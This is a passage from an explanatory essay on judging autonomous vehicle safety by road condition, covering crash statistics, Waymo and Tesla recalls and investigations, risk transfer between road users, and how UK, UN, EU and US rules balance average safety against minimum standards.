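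A 10,000-fold speed-up would cut 30 billion miles of testing to 3 million. Later work tries to fit such tests better to the car or learn more from each one. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to build a test environment that adapts to the vehicle. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) adds a risk field, a continuous measure of danger around the car, so that a learning program gets feedback long before any crash.

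These methods reduce the number of simulated miles needed, but their results depend on the traffic model's assumptions. The natural probabilities p(x) usually come from recordings of ordinary driving, and people leave different gaps and brake differently on ice. Estimating the crash rate on ice therefore requires probabilities from icy roads. Because icy roads are rare, recordings of driving on them are scarce, as are test miles.

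A second weakness, which is harder to spot, is that the estimate can miss a whole type of crash. Suppose the car in the example also crashes once in 20 million encounters with vehicles reversing out of driveways, and the tester's traffic hardly ever reverses. The 10,000 encounters would then probably include no such crash. The estimate would be half the true rate, but the calculated standard error would still be only 14%. This matters little to a tester who only wants to find failures, because each failure is useful by itself. A tester who needs a rate would have a serious error and no way to detect it from the results.

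### What crash records show by condition

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) is the most detailed public comparison by condition. It examines 548 crashes in California involving cars with level 4 automation, which can drive without a person ready to take over, but only in certain places and conditions. Abdel-Aty and Ding matched each crash with five involving human-driven cars on the same type of road and in the same place, or within five miles if there were too few crashes there. They also controlled for the day of the week and the time of day.

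A regression then estimated which features were more common in the automated crashes than in their matches. An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common:

| Feature of the crash | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55–10.79 |
| Turning | 1.99 | 1.42–2.78 |
| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20–0.58 |
| Going straight ahead | 0.30 | 0.18–0.50 |
| Running off the road | 0.02 | 0.01–0.05 |

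The abstract states that crashes of automated cars "occur more frequently" than human ones at dawn or dusk, by a factor of 5.25. The design cannot establish that. It compares crashes with other crashes and contains no miles, so it gives no crash rate for either kind of car. An invented example shows how far apart the two measures can be. Suppose both kinds of car do 90% of their miles in daylight and 10% at dawn or dusk:

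| Light | Automated car, crashes per million miles | Human driver, crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 1 | 4 |
| Dawn or dusk | 3 | 4 |

The automated car has one crash at dawn or dusk for every three in daylight, while the human driver has one for every nine. The odds ratio is therefore 3, even though the automated car is safer in both kinds of light. The ratio would rise further if automated cars simply drove more at dusk than other cars do. Abdel-Aty and Ding acknowledge that the difference in exposure rules out a direct comparison of the two groups, but their odds ratios can show where automated cars lose some of their relative advantage.

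The dusk result has other problems. Before matching, 3.5% of automated crashes happened at dawn or dusk, against 4.9% of human ones, so the direction reverses once the model accounts for the other features. The reversal may be correct, but it makes the result depend heavily on the matching. If the share among the 548 matched crashes was similar, the odds ratio is based on about 19 automated crashes. Because the matching already controls for the time of day, crashes in a matched group can differ in light only because of the season, the width of the time window or how someone filled in the form.

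The comparison for rain also changes direction. Before matching, rain was present in 11% of automated crashes and 5% of human ones. This is partly because the 11% includes driver-assistance systems, which have a larger share of their crashes in rain than level 4 cars do.

The crash records for automated and human-driven cars are not fully comparable. California requires companies that test automated cars to report minor collisions that a human driver might never report to the police, which may help explain why fatal crashes were so much rarer among the automated cases (odds ratio 0.10). Some of the "automated" crashes also happened while a person was driving. In the unmatched data, this was true of 72% of the crashes in which a level 4 car rear-ended another vehicle, and the main paper doesn't mention removing such crashes before matching.

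The result for turning is firmer than the one for lighting, because its confidence interval is narrower and turns are already known to be difficult. Left turns were also the hardest manoeuvre in the simulated junction study by Leng and colleagues. But Abdel-Aty and Ding did not examine how any company trained its software, so neither of their results is evidence about reinforcement learning.

He, Xia and Dai (2025), in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, used Californian crash reports to study what makes a crash with an automated car more severe. They combined these reports with questionnaires and data on emergency braking by driverless taxis in China, and found that adverse environments were among the recurring risk factors. However, the severity of a crash differs from the chance of having one. A car that crashes rarely but badly in fog could have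 a good crash rate and a poor severity score.

Companies have the mileage that these studies lack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), Waymo's data from 170 million fully autonomous miles indicate that its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. This is the company's own figure, and it covers one type of crash across all the roads where the cars drove. A road condition that made up 1% of those miles would cover 1.7 million miles. Human drivers would average about three reported crashes over that distance, so even a perfect record in that condition would be just enough to show that the cars were no worse than average human drivers.

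### Recalls and investigations tied to one condition

Waymo's flooding recall shows that a system with a good overall record can still have a problem with one road condition. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that the water swept it into a creek, and that crews recovered it four days later. On faster roads, the software could detect standing water and slow down but still drive into it. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, estimated that all of them had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

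On the day of the incident, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps. In May it was still developing a full remedy. Regulators call 20 April the first incident, but WPXI reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water in the same city on 4 April. The recall covers only faster roads, which may be why regulators don't count the earlier case.

Mileage-based estimates are also less reliable when a whole fleet shares a defect. The rule of three assumes that crashes are independent, but one storm can flood many roads at once, and every car on them runs the same software. A fleet can drive a hundred million dry miles and then have several failures in one bad storm. Counting storms rather than miles would give a more accurate idea of how much evidence there is.

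Waymo's cars have repeatedly had trouble with construction zones. The company recalled thousands of them in June 2026 after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). It resumed freeway service in the summer. In November, California barred its cars from the state's freeways after three of them separately entered closed construction zones in Burlingame (Engadget, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country and filed two more recalls on 19 November. It had finished the update for intersections where officers direct traffic, but was still working on the one for closed lanes (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).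 Waymo said the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of crashes would not have included them.

After some of its cars passed stopped school buses with flashing lights, Waymo updated them to fix the problem, finishing in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall because most of the known incidents had happened after the update, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Miles are a poor measure of exposure here because most of them include no school bus, but the rule of three works just as well with encounters. To show that its cars pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation, all of them after the update.

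The other major case concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, in poor visibility. FSD steers and brakes using only cameras, while a human driver has to stay ready to take over. NHTSA began investigating it in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal, and had upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect glare, dust or similar conditions, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later update might have affected three of the nine. Tesla also told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

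Calculating a crash rate from nine crashes requires knowing how many miles were driven. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the data used to train and test the system that detects poor visibility. But it requested mileage as monthly totals by driving mode and vehicle model, not by visibility, so NHTSA could use the totals to calculate crashes per mile with FSD engaged, but not crashes per mile in fog. NHTSA also cited a post by Elon Musk that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and asked Tesla whether it is accurate. Checking that claim requires mileage for each condition.

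Tesla's reply was due on 12 August. The investigation covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. It was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). That month NHTSA also began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate. None of these official documents and news reports attributes the cars' behaviour to reinforcement learning.

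### What a report for each condition should contain

A useful report needs the exposure, number of events, rate and interval for every condition. The invented example below is for a fleet that has driven 10 million miles. The upper end of each 90% interval is a 95% upper bound, as in the mileage calculation.

| Road | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
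| Dry | 9,000,000 | 9 | 1.0 | 0.5–1.7 |
| Wet | 900,000 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.4–7.0 |
| Icy | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0–30 |
| **All** | **10,000,000** | **11** | **1.1** | **0.6–1.8** |

The overall figure looks reassuring and reasonably precise, but the fleet has provided the least evidence about ice. A report that gave only rates would rank ice as the safest surface. The company should therefore name both the condition with the highest estimated rate (wet roads) and the one with the highest upper bound (icy roads) as worst groups. The car may need to drive better on wet roads, while icy roads need more evidence before anyone can tell whether the same is true there. If the company has excluded ice from the operational design domain (the roads and weather in which the car is designed to drive), it should state this in the table instead of leaving out the row.

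When there are many groups, the highest estimated rate can be misleading, because one group is likely to look bad by chance. If 20 conditions are equally safe and each should produce two crashes on average, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one will have five or more. A second period of driving can show whether that condition is really worse. The company should also define the groups before it sees the results, since otherwise it could hide a poor record on ice by merging it into a group called "wet or icy".

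Exposure is the hardest column to fill in. Crash reports usually record the weather and light, but calculating a crash rate also requires knowing the conditions for all the miles without a crash. A company can work out the light from the time and place of each trip, and rain from weather records. Grip is harder to determine because gentle driving reveals little about it, so some icy miles get recorded as dry. This makes dry roads look slightly safer than they are and icy roads look more dangerous, since the company notices ice mainly when something goes wrong.

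Each row should also give the software version, the severity of the crashes and whether the car or a person was driving. When the software changes, miles from the old version count as evidence for the new one only if there is good reason to think the update did not reduce safety in that condition. Outsiders also need access to the underlying records. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report that redactions in federal crash filings limit what the public can learn from them. If the conditions are redacted, only the company and the regulator can assign the crash to a row.

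## A better average or a minimum on every road

Requiring safety evidence for every road condition before deployment could keep automated cars off the road for years, because the evidence takes so long to collect. If the cars would crash less often than people do, some people would die during the delay in crashes that the cars would have avoided. But deploying the cars because they drive well on average can cause additional deaths in the places where they drive worse than people.

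### The argument for early deployment

In 2017, Kalra and Groves made the best-known case for early deployment in RAND's *The Enemy of Good*. They compared road deaths if automated cars go on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with deaths if sales wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, their model covers 500 scenarios that vary when the cars arrive, how quickly people adopt them and how quickly they improve. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that early deployment also saved more lives in the short term under nearly all conditions.

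The largest savings depend on the model's assumption that automated cars will improve sooner if they are on the road sooner. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* cites 35,200 American road deaths in 2015. Even if automated cars drove every mile, a 10% reduction would save 3,520 lives a year, or about 106,000 over 30 years at that level. A saving of half a million therefore has to come mostly from later improvements. The assumption is plausible for the roads where the cars drive, but a fleet in a warm, dry city will learn very little about driving on ice.

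Bhargava and Berkey (2016) argue in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* that, under certain plausible conditions, driving an ordinary car instead of riding in an automated one would be like driving drunk instead of sober. They also argue, partly by analogy with compulsory vaccination, that those conditions would justify a ban on new ordinary cars. But if people still drive more safely than the software on snowy roads, the same reasoning would make the automated car the wrong choice there.

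One reply is that nobody can detect a small improvement in time to act on it. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that American roads have about one death per 74 million miles, while robotaxi companies each claimed one to three million miles at the time. Showing that a self-driving car's fatal crash rate is 10% below the human rate would take about 22 billion miles, by Kalra and Paddock's method.

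Koopman and Widen add that a better average may not be due to the software. In one of their hypothetical examples, automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than the national fleet, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. In that example, the same cars would be even safer with human drivers.

At least one company has since reported an improvement well above 10%. The British government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites Waymo's own peer-reviewed research, which covers 56.7 million driverless miles. It found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. If those figures hold, the choice between 10% and 75% no longer matters for Waymo's present service. But they are averages for the roads and weather in which Waymo operated, so they give little support for sending the same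 cars into snow.

### Moving risk onto other people

Koopman and Widen call it "risk transfer" when total harm falls but one group of road users faces more danger. They quote Goodall, who wrote that an automated car that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians might be unacceptable, even though it would save 900 lives. The group could also be road workers, children or disabled people. Koopman (2024) treats avoiding risk transfer as a separate safety constraint, so a good average cannot make up for breaking it.

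Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that automated cars distribute risk among road users in ordinary traffic, not only when they must choose whom to hit. For example, a car that moves over to leave more room for a lorry may pass closer to a cyclist, which transfers risk to the cyclist. A policy trained on average reward can learn to do this on every drive, without anyone deliberately programming it to, if the lower risk from lorries outweighs the higher risk to cyclists.

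People can have good reasons to object even when total deaths fall. A pedestrian who never rides in an automated car bears the extra risk without getting the benefit. A cluster of similar deaths also suggests a fault that the company could fix. Courts judge each crash on its own facts, and as Koopman and Widen put it, a person who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". Public trust can also collapse after a single crash, despite a better average. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the robotaxi company Cruise had to shut down operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, although the company claimed that its data showed large average gains.

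The best reply is that almost any safety measure changes who gets hurt. ANSI, the American standards body, says on its blog that automated cars will injure some people whom human drivers would have spared, even if far fewer people are injured in total. A rule against raising anyone's risk would therefore forbid nearly any change, including most new roads. The rule is workable only for groups broad enough to measure, such as cyclists or the residents of a region, and someone has to choose those groups. Human driving already distributes risk unequally, so today's risks are a convenient baseline but not an especially fair one.

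### A case with snowy towns

Take an invented country of 10 million people, 500,000 of whom live in snowy towns. Suppose automated cars would reduce deaths by 30% elsewhere but increase them by half in those towns:

| | Human drivers | Automated cars everywhere | Automated cars outside snowy towns only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year, snowy towns | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Deaths a year, elsewhere | 940 | 658 | 658 |
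| **Total** | **1,000** | **748** | **718** |
| Deaths per 100,000 people, snowy towns | 12 | 18 | 12 |

Replacing human drivers with automated cars everywhere would lower the average annual risk from 10 in 100,000 to 7.5, so people who didn't know where in the country they would live would choose it. But residents of snowy towns already know where they live, and their risk would rise from 12 in 100,000 to 18. A standard that protects each group would therefore forbid using automated cars everywhere.

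However, waiting two years for a car that can handle snow would save 60 people in snowy towns but lead to 564 more deaths elsewhere. This is the strongest argument for early deployment, and defenders of minimum standards have to answer it.

As the last column shows, keeping the cars out of snowy towns protects the residents and saves 30 more lives a year than using the cars everywhere. This restriction improves both the average and the minimum because the designers can separate the dangerous roads from the rest.

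They can't always do so. In Goodall's example, the pedestrians who die and the occupants who survive use the same streets. If all the extra pedestrian deaths happened at night, a ban on night driving would prevent them, but the cars would no longer save occupants at night. A lower speed on dark streets with pedestrians might protect both groups, though trips would take longer. If no such change works, people have to decide whether 900 fewer deaths justify 100 more among pedestrians, which they can't do with better statistics alone.

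### Declining the road

The formal way to keep a car off certain roads is to restrict its operational design domain. This makes a minimum standard practical, since the car needs to meet it only where it drives. But people outside the domain get no service. In the example, residents of snowy towns who can drive face the same risk as before. Those who cannot drive because of age or disability may have had the most to gain from an automated taxi. A ban on night driving would similarly affect shift workers.

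How much residents lose depends on how the company draws the boundary. If it excludes the towns from its map, they have no service even in July. If it excludes snow, they lose service only in bad weather, but the car has to recognise that weather reliably. A minimum standard also gives a company no reason to expand its domain. If a snowy region is small or poor, serving it may never repay the cost of testing, so a government that wants service there would have to pay for it or make it a condition of the licence.

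Conditions can also change during a trip. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires an automated car to anticipate leaving its domain and, when it reaches the boundary, to perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which means stopping in the safest possible place. The conditions the car must recognise include rain, snow, fog, light and lane markings. Tyre grip isn't on the list, although the manufacturer sets the domain's boundaries and could add it.

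The planned stop should normally need no more than 4 metres per second squared of braking. From 25 metres per second, stopping at that rate takes 78 metres, while stopping on ice takes more than 300. A car may already be on ice when it detects the boundary, so it needs training on ice even if it is not meant to drive there.

Stopping can be dangerous too. Koopman and Widen point out that a stopped car may be hit by other vehicles or block emergency services. A sudden storm could stop hundreds of cars at once. Operators can avoid some of these stops by refusing new trips when the forecast is bad and leaving enough time to finish those under way.

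### The cost of excess caution

A car can also be too cautious on roads within its domain. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet that is hit from behind twice as often as human drivers, with the other driver legally at fault every time. A common cause of such crashes is "phantom braking", where the car brakes hard for no reason that the driver behind can see. A standard that counted only crashes where the automated car was at fault would miss these, so Koopman and Widen want companies to beat human drivers on total crashes as well as at-fault crashes. One respondent quoted in *Automated vehicles* warned that very cautious cars might also provoke other drivers to drive aggressively.

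Slow or unreliable service can send passengers back to their own cars. Suppose an automated car has 50% of a human driver's death rate, and extra caution would lower that to 45%. If the slower trips send more than about 9% of passengers back to driving, total deaths rise. On an icy road where the automated car is no safer than a human driver, passengers who go back to driving don't add to the deaths, so extra caution there is much less likely to raise the total. This favours a car that slows down on ice over one that drives slowly everywhere, and it supports Greenberg and colleagues' willingness to accept unnecessary caution on some roads, provided they aren't most of the roads people use.

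### What the rules require

Governments have mostly combined the two standards. This was the position in late 2026:

| Rules | Status | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Act passed in 2024, detailed principles in draft | Roads must become safer overall | Careful and competent driver |
| United Nations | Adopted in June 2026 | No unreasonable risk | Competent and careful driver |
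| European Union | In force, with limits on numbers | Overall risk no higher than with manual driving | Specified manoeuvres |
| United States (federal) | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles | No set figure for driving | Recalls for particular defects |

The British rules come closest to explicitly requiring both. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that aim for automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. "Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. It is a higher standard than the average driver meets, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

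The draft principles would have cars adapt to road and weather conditions and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The word "disproportionate" leaves room for small increases, without which the rule would be impossible to satisfy. The draft also calls for comparisons with human drivers to come from similar places and circumstances, so a company could not compare its own record in fair weather with human drivers' crashes in winter.

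However, these are considerations for a minister to weigh, and the minister could still approve a car that fails one of them. The draft sets no crash rate because British fleets are too small to provide the evidence, so assessors would judge the car's behaviour instead. They could tell whether it slows down on a wet road, but not how often it would crash there. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, had warned in an earlier consultation that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences. According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, the latest consultation closed on 9 September, and the final principles are due before Parliament in 2027.

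The UN rules, which a UN forum adopted in June, use nearly the same benchmark (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The manufacturer first declares the roads, speeds and weather in which the system will operate, and the system may be active only under those conditions (All About Industries, *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*). Approval depends less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and its "safety case", a structured argument with evidence (session reports in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

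Whether this protects every road within the declared domain depends on how the manufacturer interprets the benchmark. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets manufacturers compare their cars with a reference driver, assess particular behaviours or combine approaches, without presuming that any of these is better. A manufacturer could therefore make its case for each condition separately or rely mainly on an overall comparison, and the approval authority would have to notice the difference. The regulation was expected to take effect about a month after adoption according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, but in early 2027 according to the British consultation paper.

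The EU's own approval rules, in place since 2022, define unreasonable risk as an "overall level of risk" above that of manual driving in comparable services and situations. A footnote suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use another measure. At 50 km/h, that is one death in about 310 million miles, far below the average death rate for human driving in the United States. But the limit applies to all driving combined, so the death rate on ice could still be far above it.

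The same regulation also sets minimums for particular manoeuvres. For example, if another vehicle cuts in while travelling 60 km/h slower, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to impact is at least 1.64 seconds, "independently of environmental conditions". That figure is based on braking at 6 metres per second squared. On ice, braking would take about 8.6 seconds, so no car could meet the requirement by braking alone, and the manufacturer would have to exclude ice from the domain or justify different values. The rules for turning across traffic apply only to dry, sound road surfaces. They allow for approaching drivers having to brake at up to 3 metres per second squared, which is also too hard for ice.

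The EU also limits possible harm by capping the number of vehicles. Under its small-series scheme, companies can register at most 1,500 of each type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift this cap in March, starting with cars that park themselves.

The United States does not require vehicles to be approved before sale. Koopman and Widen (2024) explain that manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which cover areas such as crash protection and rear-view cameras, and that regulators can audit them afterwards. American officials supported the UN drafts in January 2026 and planned to publish the global version for public comment. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), NHTSA sent the UN group a paper in October with possible chapters on safety cases, work zones and emergency responders, but this list does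 not bind manufacturers.

In practice, American regulators enforce minimums after something goes wrong, as with Waymo's flooding recall. This approach can protect people on an unusual road without billions of miles of evidence, but only after a car has failed there.
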